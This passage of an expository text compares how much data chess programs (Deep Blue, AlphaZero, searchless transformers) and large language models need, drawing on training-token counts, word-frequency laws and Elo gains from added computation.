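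Cyc's history also weakens the capacity-growth argument, because faster computers don't make people write assertions much faster. A person who can write 40 a day will still write about 40 after a thousandfold increase in storage, or perhaps somewhat more with better tools. The supply of hand-written knowledge grows with the number of people employed to write it, which doesn't double every two years.

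### Reading without learning to read

FRUMP did pick up some information from the news wire. When UPI reported the death of the anthropologist Margaret Mead in November 1978, her name wasn't in the program's dictionary. FRUMP guessed from the capital letters and a list of first names that she was a woman, and created a permanent record for her. But it missed her age, 76, because the script for deaths didn't include age, and it couldn't record her occupation because nobody had entered the word "anthropologist". Reading another thousand obituaries would have given it more names, but wouldn't have taught it to record ages or to recognize the word "anthropologist".

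FRUMP most obviously lacked labour, but it needed so much because it had no method for learning words and scripts from the stories it read. By 1992 Dreyfus thought neural networks offered an alternative to writing knowledge by hand. A network's designers supply examples of inputs with the correct outputs, and the network adjusts its own parameters until it can produce those outputs, so nobody has to write down the rules that connect them.

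Memory capacity may matter more for a program that learns from examples. FRUMP's 9.4 million bits of main memory were plenty for 48 scripts and a small dictionary. But at 600 words a story, that memory would have held the text alone of only about 330 stories, fewer than the number of items UPI sent on 5 April.

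## Where chess programs get their data

Like FRUMP, Deep Blue relied on knowledge that people had written for it, but it needed much less because it could calculate the rest. Later chess programs replaced most of this handwritten knowledge with examples, nearly all of which were produced by computers.

### Deep Blue's search and its files

A chess program chooses a move by search, which means looking at the positions its legal moves lead to, then at the opponent's possible replies, then at its own answers to those, and so on. It can't follow every continuation to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions it has reached with a formula called the evaluation function. It then works backwards, assuming that each player will choose the move with the best score for that player.

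Alpha-beta pruning avoids much of this work without changing the answer. Suppose the program has found that one move keeps the game level, and then that a second move lets the opponent win a queen. That reply is enough to reject the second move, so the program doesn't need to look at the opponent's other replies.

Deep Blue searched with 480 chips built for chess, which together examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. Its predecessor Deep Thought, which Kasparov beat in 1989, examined about 700,000 a second. At an average of 126 million positions a second, Deep Blue examined about 23 billion in a three-minute search.

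People supplied comparatively little data. The evaluation function recognized about 8,000 features of a position, such as an exposed king or a rook on an open file, and Deep Blue's designers set most of the weights by hand. Grandmasters helped them prepare an opening book of about 4,000 positions with recommended moves. Deep Blue also had a file of about 700,000 master games. If a position was in the file but not in the book, the program favored moves that strong players had often played with good results. The file could help only in the opening, because most games soon reach a position nobody has played before.

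Recording a move usually takes 12 bits, six for the square the piece leaves and six for the square it reaches. If an average game has 80 moves, counting both players', the whole file comes to about 670 million bits, two-thirds of the billion that Turing allowed for conversation.

Deep Blue also had tables giving the correct result for every position with five or fewer pieces on the board, and for some with six. To make such tables, a computer starts from all the positions in which a player is checkmated, marks as won every position from which the opponent could move into one of them, and continues backwards until it can mark no more. This takes only the rules and a lot of computation, so Deep Blue was already using some data that a computer had made.

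### AlphaZero's games against itself

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, used no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program began with the rules of chess and a neural network with random parameters. It then repeatedly played against itself (self-play), as Samuel's checkers program had done, and trained on the data from those games.

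1. The network takes a position and gives each possible move a probability. It also gives the position a value between −1 and 1, which predicts whether the player to move will lose or win.
2. The program runs 800 simulations from that position, each following one line of play. It prefers moves that the network thinks likely, that have led to good values so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried.
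3. It chooses a move at random, with the odds in proportion to the number of simulations that began with each one. Then it does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends.
4. The rules determine the result, which counts as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
5. Training adjusts the network's parameters to fit the results and the searches better, and the next games use the adjusted network.

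In the last step, training reduces the following error:

error = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

*v* is the network's predicted value and *z* is the actual result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term is a sum over all the moves, where *p* is the probability the network gave a move and *π* is the share of simulations that went to it. If the network gave a move a probability of 0.1 but 600 of the 800 simulations chose it, training pushes the 0.1 towards 0.75. The last term discourages very large parameters (*θ*), and *c* sets how strongly.

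The loop works because search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training teaches the network to guess immediately the moves that previously took 800 simulations to find, so the next search starts from a better guess. At first the play is close to random, but some games still end in checkmate, and the network learns from those results.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours. It trained in 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions. Each move took 40 milliseconds, so at 80 moves a game, a single processor would have needed about four and a half years to play all the games. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialized processors to generate the data by playing these games, and 64 of a newer type to train the network on it.

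After four hours of training, AlphaZero was playing better than Stockfish, a conventional program that had won the 2016 computer championship. The fully trained version won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72. The two programs ran on very different hardware, and each had one minute for every move, so the score is only a rough measure of how much stronger AlphaZero was. But it leaves little doubt that a program can reach the highest level without human examples. During training, AlphaZero also discovered and often played each of the 12 openings most popular among people.

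People still did some of the work. AlphaZero's designers invented the method, gave the program the rules, arranged the network's input as a grid like the board, and counted very long games as draws. This work would have been the same for one game as it was for the 44 million that AlphaZero played.

### Playing without search

AlphaZero still searched when it played, though it examined only about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could play well without searching.

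Their positions came from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess, a free chess website, in February 2023. After removing duplicates, they had about 530 million positions. They had a 2023 version of Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, and trained the network on these estimates rather than on the players' moves or on who had won. At 50 milliseconds each, the 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days, or about 24 years.

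These values fill 1.2 terabytes. The largest network has 270 million parameters, which at two bytes each take up about half a gigabyte, less than a two-thousandth of the space the values fill. The network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, of which there are about 30 in a typical position, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate.

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score about 64 percent, counting a draw as half a win. On Lichess, the largest network reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 after 174 games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap. People tend to resign lost games, while programs play on, so the network can still fail to win. Programs may also take better advantage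 of its occasional tactical mistakes. Finally, people and programs seldom play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be on quite the same scale.

The network's input is only the current position, so a separate check flagged any move that would repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. In easily won positions, the network sometimes switched from one winning plan to another without finishing the game. To prevent this, the program used Stockfish when the network's five best moves all had an estimated chance of winning above 99 percent, so "without search" is slightly too strong a description of those games.

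Still, the network could handle many positions that were not in its training data. It solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33 percent of their starting positions were in that data. AlphaZero, using search, solved 95.6 percent.

AlphaZero played much better when it searched. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs, a later version of AlphaZero was rated 2470 when it ran 400 simulations for each move, but 1777 when it played its network's first choice. Their own network was rated 2299. It had learned from Stockfish's searches beforehand, so it had less need to search during the game.

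### How many examples a network needs

Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks of several sizes on 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million games. The 10,000 games yielded 17 million move values, but networks with 7 million parameters or more still overfitted this data, meaning that they learned peculiarities of the training positions that didn't help with new ones. The problem disappeared at 100,000 games. Networks of every size solved more puzzles when trained on more data, and larger networks generally did better as long as they had enough data.

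The researchers could get more data without adding games. Using 1 million games, they compared a network that learned a value for every legal move with one that learned a single value for each position. The first had 1.6 billion examples and the second about 55 million. The first was 235 rating points stronger, enough for an expected score of about 79 percent against the second. When both networks had 40 million examples, the difference disappeared, so most of the advantage seems to have come from the extra examples, which took only more of Stockfish's time to produce.

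Repeated positions were much less useful. Opening positions turn up in thousands of games, and a network trained on them as often as they occurred in play solved 49.9 percent of the puzzles, compared with 83.3 percent for one trained on every position equally often. Giving Stockfish ten times as long to work out each value made no clear difference to the puzzle results. These comparisons used a small network of 9 million parameters, and a larger one might benefit more from better values.

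Even the largest network remained weaker than Stockfish, and Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether more data would close the gap. A network that learns to imitate a teacher is also unlikely to become much better than it. AlphaZero's loop doesn't have this limit, because a stronger network makes the next search stronger.

### Positions unlike the training data

After so many examples, a network might have learned to play chess in general, or only to handle positions like those it has seen. To find out, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained another network of 270 million parameters on positions from the same collection. It learned only the best move in each position, and nothing prevented it from choosing illegal moves.

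The researchers first removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn has reached the far side of the board and become another piece. In some of these, one player has three queens. The training data therefore contained no such positions, and the researchers could use them as a test.

| Positions | Legal moves | Agreed with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
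| More pieces of one type than a player starts with | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial positions with up to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had learned to follow the rules in almost every position. In a set of 1,000 puzzles with unfamiliar combinations of pieces, it made only four illegal moves. All four moved a pinned piece, one that has to stay where it is because moving it would expose the king.

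The figures for agreement with Stockfish are harder to interpret. At the start of a game several moves are about equally good, so a network can choose a different move from Stockfish's and still play well. In the shuffled starting positions, 88.8 percent of the network's moves were among Stockfish's ten best. With up to 15 white knights on the board, only 13.8 percent were, so the network could probably no longer distinguish good moves from bad ones in those positions.

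Whole games showed a similar pattern. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, which starts from the shuffled positions. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. The network usually made legal moves but came last, with 107 wins in 500 games. It had not been given the new aim of the game, whereas its opponents were programmed with the rules of Horde.

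Search has an advantage in a new game because a program that knows the rules can start calculating at once, though it may still need a suitable way to score positions. A network that has learned only from examples needs new ones. People also seem to depend partly on familiar positions, since the network's Lichess rating against a mixture of people and programs was almost the same in Chess960 (1571) as in ordinary chess (1550).

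### How the rules produce data

The table compares the three programs.

| | Deep Blue | AlphaZero | Network of Ruoss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 700,000 | None | 10 million, for their positions |
| Training examples | Few, because people set most weights | 44 million games against itself | 15.3 billion move values |
| Size of what it uses to judge positions | About 8,000 features | 27.6 million parameters (2020 version) | 270 million parameters |
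| Work during a game | 100–200 million positions a second | 80,000 positions a second | About 30 estimates a move |

The programs with more training data needed less calculation during a game, but other searches had already done that calculation while producing the training examples.

Chess programs can generate their own data using the rules of chess. The rules determine which positions can follow from any given position, so a program can keep generating new ones. They also determine the result of every finished game, so the program can find out whether its moves worked without a person's help. The number of possible positions is finite but far larger than any computer could ever use, so in practice only computation limits the supply of data.

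The first premise of the capacity-growth argument is therefore correct about the data that people have to supply, since AlphaZero needed the rules but no human games. The premise is wrong about training examples, at least for these methods, because AlphaZero played far more games than any person could in a lifetime.

The capacity-growth argument works well for chess because a faster computer produces more games, and more games produce a stronger program, with hardly any extra human work. Faster computers did not improve FRUMP or Cyc in this way. A program could generate millions of stories about robbers and elevator shafts, but it would have no rule for deciding whether the people in them behaved as real people do. Some tasks involving text do have such a check, such as writing code, which either passes its tests or fails them. But no comparable rule shows whether a reader has correctly understood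 why the robbers left Mr. Hug alive.

### How well language models play

General language models instead learn chess largely from game records and writing about chess that happen to be in their training text. Ruoss and colleagues tested one from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which reached a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess. They left out GPT-4, a generally more capable model, because it had struggled in an earlier test to finish a game without making illegal moves.

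Many later models were also weak at chess. *LLM CHESS* (2025) estimated models' ratings on the scale of the website chess.com by having them play a chess program with adjustable strength. OpenAI's o3 was the only model it rated above the average chess.com player, who has a rating of about 611.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had models available in February 2026 play 40 games against each of the others. A model received the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. If it chose an illegal move, it was told only that the move was invalid, and after four failed attempts it lost the game. On a scale that sets the weakest model's rating to zero, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with 1325, OpenAI's o3 had 1009, its newer GPT-5.2 had 933, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had 236. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 implies an expected score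 of more than 99 percent for Gemini, so models that can all discuss a newspaper article may differ greatly at chess. The models were roughly level in the opening, and most differences appeared in the middle of the game, when positions become less familiar.

The most recent ratings are much higher. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) estimated Lichess blitz ratings of 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The median grandmaster on Lichess is rated 2730. That 529-point gap means Gemini would be expected to score about 5 percent against the grandmaster, who would have little chance against Stockfish. These ratings are on a different scale from those in *LLM CHESS* and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, so they don't show exactly how much the models improved. But they put both models well above a typical Lichess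 player, and newer models may be stronger.

Bhaskar and colleagues got much closer to grandmaster level with a specialized model called QUEEN. They connected a small general language model to a chess network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project based on AlphaZero's method. They first trained the connection on questions about where the pieces were and what they could do, using a program to generate and check the answers. QUEEN then improved through a loop much like AlphaZero's, but with explanations in English. It analyzed the positions after its most promising moves, combined the results into an explanation of the current position, and learned to produce that explanation directly. Each round began with about 400,000 positions, and Stockfish helped identify mistakes. After seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating had risen from 1782 to 2697.

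## How much text a language model learns from, and why it needs so much

General language models learn mostly by guessing the next word of a text while the rest is hidden, then checking the guess against the actual word. They can do this without human help, even though no rule can check whether a program has understood an article.

### Guessing the next word

Suppose a language model is learning from the article FRUMP misread, about the girdle designer, and comes to the sentence "The arrival of pantyhose had killed her business."

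1. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on the language model of that name, has 200,019 entries.
2. Using the text so far, the network gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.
3. Training compares these probabilities with the token the writer used, and adjusts the network's parameters to make that token more probable.
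4. The writer's token joins the text so far, whatever the network predicted, and the network predicts the one after it.

The measure of error is called the loss:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ

*N* is the number of tokens, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the network gave the *i*-th token before receiving it. If the network gave "business" a probability of one in four, that token adds 2 bits to the sum. A probability of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits. A network that gave all 200,019 tokens equal probability would lose 17.6 bits on every token, which is near where an untrained network starts. The formula closely resembles the second term of AlphaZero's error, except that AlphaZero's target divided the weight among several moves, and here all of it goes to the token the writer chose.

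Predicting different words in the sentence takes different knowledge. After "had", grammar allows "killed" but not "kills". After "killed her", grammar helps little, because "husband" fits as well as "business". The network predicts better if it has learned that women bought pantyhose instead of girdles, and that people who sell a product suffer when customers switch to another. It also helps if the network uses the fact that the designer is planning a comeback, which makes her death unlikely.

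But the loss measures how well the network predicts what people write, and what people write isn't always true. If newspapers often repeat a mistake, a network lowers its loss by learning the mistake. The network couldn't predict some tokens however much it knew, such as the designer's name when it first appears. Knowing about girdles improves perhaps a few predictions in the article, while knowing that "of" often follows "arrival" helps in thousands of other articles. A network can therefore predict most tokens well and still know very little about clothes.

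### Training runs from 2020 to 2026

Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) wrote in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* that the language models of the time, including GPT-3, learned from tens or even hundreds of billions of words. Developers now report training on trillions of tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports 36 trillion, in 119 languages and dialects, for Alibaba's. Xiaomi's model has the largest count in the table below.

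| Model | Developer | Year | Training tokens |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | Up to hundreds of billions of words |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 2025 | About 40 trillion, not all text |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | 2026 | 25 trillion |
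| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | 2026 | 33.55 trillion |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 2026 | About 48 trillion, not all text |

Of the other 2026 figures, the one for GLM-5 comes from *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), a table that quotes developers' announcements, and the rest come from *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and Microsoft's report. The Llama 3.1 figure is also from the tracker. The figure for Llama 4 Scout, whose training data included public posts from Facebook and Instagram, is from Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*.

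OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish these counts for their leading models, so the largest training runs may exceed any in the table. Some developers withhold the number even when they release the model for free, and the tracker lists Mistral Large 2 and xAI's Grok-1 as undisclosed.

At 800 tokens a story, 15 trillion tokens equal about 19 billion newspaper stories. Most of the material isn't news, however. Microsoft AI lists news as a source along with web pages, computer code, books and academic papers.

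Tokens are also an unreliable measure of how much text a model learns from. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model whose tokenizer can merge several words into one token. Its 12.5 trillion tokens of training data would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers in the comparison, so a difference of a fifth between two models' token counts may not mean that one learned from more text.

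People did not write all of this text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run of 17 trillion tokens that mixed web text with computer-generated text, and according to the tracker, its developers had over 8 trillion tokens of generated text. Microsoft AI used no text from language models for its main run of 30 trillion tokens, and tried to remove any that was already in its sources. Its count is therefore a better guide to how much text people wrote.

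### Dividing by chess

The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play chess without search is easy to compare with a language model, because it is also a transformer and learned from a fixed collection of examples. If a language model trains on 15 trillion tokens, it uses about 28,000 tokens for each of the 530 million positions in the chess collection. But the chess network learned from 15.3 billion move values, and the ratio of tokens to move values is only about 1,000.

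The ratio shrinks further if both sides are measured in tokens. Ruoss and colleagues wrote each example as a string of 79 tokens, 77 of which describe the position. All the examples together come to 1.2 trillion tokens, so the language model's 15 trillion are only about 12 times as many. This comparison overstates the chess data, because each position appears about 29 times, once for each legal move, and the network predicts only one value per example, while a language model has to predict every token. Counting predictions gives the ratio of 1,000, which is probably the fairest of the three.

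*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) reports a larger chess collection, with 3.1 billion positions and 54.3 billion move values.

| What the comparison counts | Language model | Chess | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tokens against positions | 15 trillion | 530 million | 28,000 |
| Tokens against positions, larger collection | 15 trillion | 3.1 billion | 4,800 |
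| Tokens against move values | 15 trillion | 15.3 billion | 1,000 |
| Tokens against move values, larger collection | 15 trillion | 54.3 billion | 280 |
| Tokens on both sides | 15 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 12 |
| Parameters (Kimi K2) | 1 trillion | 270 million | 3,700 |
| Parameters in use at a time (Kimi K2) | 32 billion | 270 million | 120 |
| Tokens against moves in Deep Blue's file of games | 15 trillion | 56 million | 270,000 |
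| Tokens against human games for AlphaZero | 15 trillion | 0 | No finite ratio |

Kimi K2 has two entries for parameters because only a small part of the network processes each token. Many recent language models use this design, called a mixture of experts. The gap in parameters also depends on which chess program is used for comparison. AlphaZero's network was even smaller, and Kimi K2 is about 36,000 times its size.

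The ratio in the bottom row depends on whether the rules of chess count as data. AlphaZero needed no human games, so people supplied infinitely more data for language than for chess, or about four billion times more if the rules count and take 3,000 words to write down. On the other measures, language needs between one and five orders of magnitude more than chess. The second premise of the capacity-growth argument therefore holds on almost any measure, though "several orders of magnitude" overstates the difference on some of them.

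All the language figures, however, measure how much text developers used, which may be far more than a model needs to read a newspaper. A model that learns 119 languages and several programming languages does much more than the chess network, and most of what it learns is of no use to somebody who wants answers about an English news story.

Developers also use extra text to save money, because a small network is cheaper to run than a large one and more training can partly make up for its size. Microsoft AI treats 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter as close to the most efficient amount for training, but typically uses 500 to 1,000 for its main models to keep them small. Its model has 34.7 billion active parameters, so the efficient amount would have been about 3.5 to 7 trillion tokens, but it was trained on 30 trillion.

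### Why a new fact differs from a new position

Most words and facts are rare, which is a common explanation for why a language model needs so much text, but chess positions are rare too. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible positions at 10⁴⁷, and Ruoss and colleagues found that only 14.7 percent of the positions in a new set of games had appeared in their training data, most of them from the first few moves. By this measure, a new newspaper article is more familiar than a new chess game, because it consists mostly of words that a reader has seen many times.

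An unfamiliar chess position still obeys the rules of chess, so a network that has learned good general principles can often apply them. But understanding a newspaper article requires facts that can't be worked out from general principles, such as that Mr. Hug lived in Queens or that pantyhose replaced girdles. A network has to get each such fact from its training data or from the article itself.

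Statistics of word use give some idea of how thinly this knowledge is spread. According to Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is its place in a list of words from the most to the least common. For English, a rough version is 0.1/*r*. The tenth word in the list then makes up about one percent of all text, while the 100,000th occurs about once in a million words. A related rule, Heaps' law, describes how vocabulary grows:

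*V* = *K* × *n*^β

*V* is the number of different words in a text of *n* words, and *K* and β depend on the kind of text. If β is one half, a typical value for English, doubling the text increases the number of different words by 41 percent, and doubling the vocabulary takes four times as much text. New words become scarcer as a collection grows but don't run out. This pattern underlies the sparse data problem that Lillian Lee described.

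Facts can be rarer than the words that express them. Suppose one story in ten million mentions that pantyhose ruined the market for girdles. A billion words is about 1.7 million stories, so the fact would probably not appear in them at all. It would appear about 1,900 times in 15 trillion tokens.

One mention may not be enough for a network to learn a fact. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) trained small language models to memorize a collection of text completely. The smallest collection had 60 million distinct tokens, and each model trained on 39.3 billion tokens, so it went through the collection about 655 times. The models may not have needed that many passes, but people don't usually have to read a story hundreds of times to remember who was in it. If networks learn slowly from each mention, a collection needs many copies or paraphrases of a fact,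 and the token count goes up more because of the training method than because of language.

The world also changes, whereas the rules of chess have hardly changed for more than a century. The training data for Llama 4 stops in August 2024, according to Microsoft's specifications page, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, so the model cannot have learned from that data who won a later election. This matters less for reading the news than one might expect, because a report of an election usually names the winner. The reader mostly needs older, more lasting knowledge, such as what an election is. But reporters leave out recent background when they assume everybody knows it, and a model with old training data may not know it.

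Developers can't avoid these problems by having a program make up news, as AlphaZero made up games, but a language model can rewrite text that people supplied. The tracker describes a small model called Monad, trained on 200 billion tokens that a computer generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, or about 4 million tokens per article. Rewriting on this scale may help a network that learns slowly, by showing it each fact in many wordings, but it adds little information that wasn't in the articles or already learned by the model that rewrote them.

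### Millions of words for grammar, billions for common sense

If a network needs most of its text to learn rare facts, it should be able to learn grammar from much less. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2020 with versions of RoBERTa, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence rather than only predict the next one. They compared models trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books with the standard RoBERTa, which was trained on about 30 billion words that also included news and other web pages.

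One test consisted of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ by a single edit that makes one of them unacceptable, and a model scores a point if it assigns the acceptable one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50 percent. Models trained on 100 million words scored within 9 percentage points of people, and training on 30 billion words added only 6 points. The models learned subject-verb agreement mostly between 1 million and 10 million words of training. They never became good at quantifiers. For example, "Nobody ate more than two cookies" is acceptable, but "Nobody ate at least two cookies" isn't.

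The researchers also kept each network's parameters fixed and trained a small separate program to identify information such as parts of speech from the network's internal activity. If the program did much better than it could with a random network, the trained network presumably contained the information. On average across ten such tasks, the models made 90 percent of the possible improvement with fewer than 20 million words of training text.

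On one of the ten tasks, unlike the others, the score improved clearly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. The task was to work out what a pronoun refers to when the answer depends on knowledge of the world. For example, in "The box didn't fit in the pen because it was too small", "it" is the pen, but if the last word is "large", "it" is the box. This is close to Bar-Hillel's problem of the toy box.

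The results were similar on five tests of language understanding, which included answering yes-or-no questions about a passage and choosing the more likely cause of an event. On most of them, scores improved fastest after 1 billion words and showed little sign of levelling off at 30 billion. Zhang and colleagues expected further gains with 10 to 100 times more text. Fifteen trillion tokens is about 375 times as much text as 30 billion words.

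A hundred million words are about 130 million tokens, fewer than the 530 million positions in the chess collection and less than a hundred-thousandth of 15 trillion tokens. So learning grammar alone may well take no more data than learning chess. Extra text would probably help more with McCarthy's question about whether Mr. Hug wanted to be crushed than with his question about Hug's address, because models seem to need billions of words to learn common sense.

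This conclusion is less certain than the one about grammar. The evidence for common sense comes mainly from one noisy task, and when the researchers measured common sense a second way, the program failed to learn it at all. Zhang and colleagues also suggest another explanation: a network may contain information well before it can use it, in which case the extra text helps the network use information more than it adds new information. Because the 30 billion words came partly from news and web pages, some of the improvement could also be due to the kind of text rather than the amount.

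An experiment by Colin Raffel and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues discuss, seems to contradict theirs. Raffel's group found that models trained on about 500 million words of text did about as well on such tests as models trained on 34 billion. But they trained all their models for the same length of time, so the models with 500 million words went through them about 68 times. The amount of distinct text may therefore matter less than the total amount of training, within limits. If so, part of the apparent need for data is a need for computation, and the capacity-growth argument is slightly stronger, because computation is easier to buy than new text.

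### How much a parameter can hold

Researchers can estimate how much of this text ends up in the network. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes experiments with facts in a simple form, such as that the capital of the USA is Washington D.C. The researchers used controlled collections of these facts so that they could calculate how many bits of information there were to learn. For instance, a fact that picks one of 1,024 equally likely cities contains 10 bits. The paper reports that language models can store at most about 2 bits of such knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter takes up only 8 bits of memory.

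A 2025 study by Morris and colleagues, summarized in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), gave a somewhat higher estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models. It measured how much a model memorizes, excluding the general patterns it learns, and found that models memorize until they reach their capacity.

If each parameter stores 2 bits, a network with 500 million parameters could hold Turing's billion bits. Minsky's 10 million facts, at 100 bytes each, would need 4 billion parameters. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that 7 billion parameters are enough to store more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, however, Lu and colleagues calculated in 2024 that a network would need about a trillion parameters, and 100 passes through the data, to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a free database. The two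 estimates concern different collections, but they differ by more than a hundredfold, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

Both are consistent with a model keeping far less than it reads. At 2 bits per parameter, Kimi K2's trillion parameters would hold 250 gigabytes. Its training data, at 4.5 bytes per token, would fill about 70 terabytes, or roughly 280 times as much. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the network could store less than one percent of the text word for word. It has to rely on patterns that apply to many sentences, and on the facts that training reinforced most.

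Some of the text also seems to take up room without contributing much. *Physics of Language Models* reports that a model stored significantly more knowledge when each training text began with the name of its website, such as wikipedia.org. The model could then learn which sites were rich in facts and prioritize them. With better text or better labels, a model might need fewer tokens to learn the same amount.

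DeepSeek's two models of 2026 trained on almost the same amount of text but differ greatly in size. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and trained on 33 trillion. The smaller model scored lower on tests of knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its size. With more time to reason, it got comparable results on reasoning tasks, but the extra time did not make up for facts it hadn't stored.

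## How much improvement more data and computation buy

Chess has the longest record of how much extra capacity improves performance, because chess programs have had ratings for decades. In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten published a graph of these ratings on the blog of Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy. The ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, by about 50 Elo points a year, while computing power grew by about 60 percent a year. Felten was arguing against forecasts of an explosion in machine intelligence, on the grounds that exponential growth in a program's inputs can produce only linear growth in its performance.

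The capacity-growth argument needs no more than that, since a line that keeps rising at the same rate eventually reaches any level.

Some readers objected that the line was straight only because of the Elo scale. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so if a program gains 50 points a year, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of ten every eight years. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the same observation about games in general. Felten agreed in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that Elo and odds give identical predictions, but he preferred Elo because the US Chess Federation sorts players into evenly spaced classes 200 points wide. One reader replied that any numerical scale is arbitrary because we only have a ranking of players, and Felten conceded that this was arguably true of chess. It is at least as true of reading, which has no agreed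 scale.

### What a doubling adds in chess

If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, a program must examine 10,000 sequences to look four moves ahead and a million to look six moves ahead. A hundred times the computing power therefore lets the program look only two moves further, and every doubling adds the same fraction of a move. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) attributes the straight line to the exponential growth in computing power matching the exponential growth in the number of sequences.

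Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured the effect of computing power on the strength of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. A program rated 73 points above its opponent should score about 60 percent. Deep Blue's designers had planned on 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed. Deep Blue was on average about 180 times as fast as Deep Thought, so at these two rates the extra speed should have been worth between 450 and 550 points.

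In these data, computing power accounts for 88 percent of the variation in ratings. But software improved over the same decades as hardware, so some of that 88 percent probably reflects better programming. Thompson and colleagues mention a study that found a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 personal computer.

Giving one program different amounts of time avoids this problem. In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, a thread on the chess programming forum TalkChess, a contributor compared versions of the chess program Komodo. Going from 3 to 6 seconds a move added 90 points, and going from 30 to 60 seconds added 70. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) quotes a conversion between speed and rating from Stockfish's developers, which works out at 99 points per doubling. The estimates are fairly close, but the Komodo figures suggest that each doubling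 adds a little less than the one before. If so, the historical line stayed straight partly because people kept improving the programs.

The line also can't rise forever, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Felten cited an estimate by the computer scientist Ken Regan that perfect play would rate about 3600, and expected progress to level off within a few years. *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* notes that one rating list already had Stockfish 14 at 3745, and the Stockfish project reports that version 18 is up to 46 points stronger than version 17. Different lists use different scales, so these ratings don't disprove Regan's estimate, but the levelling off has taken longer than Felten expected.

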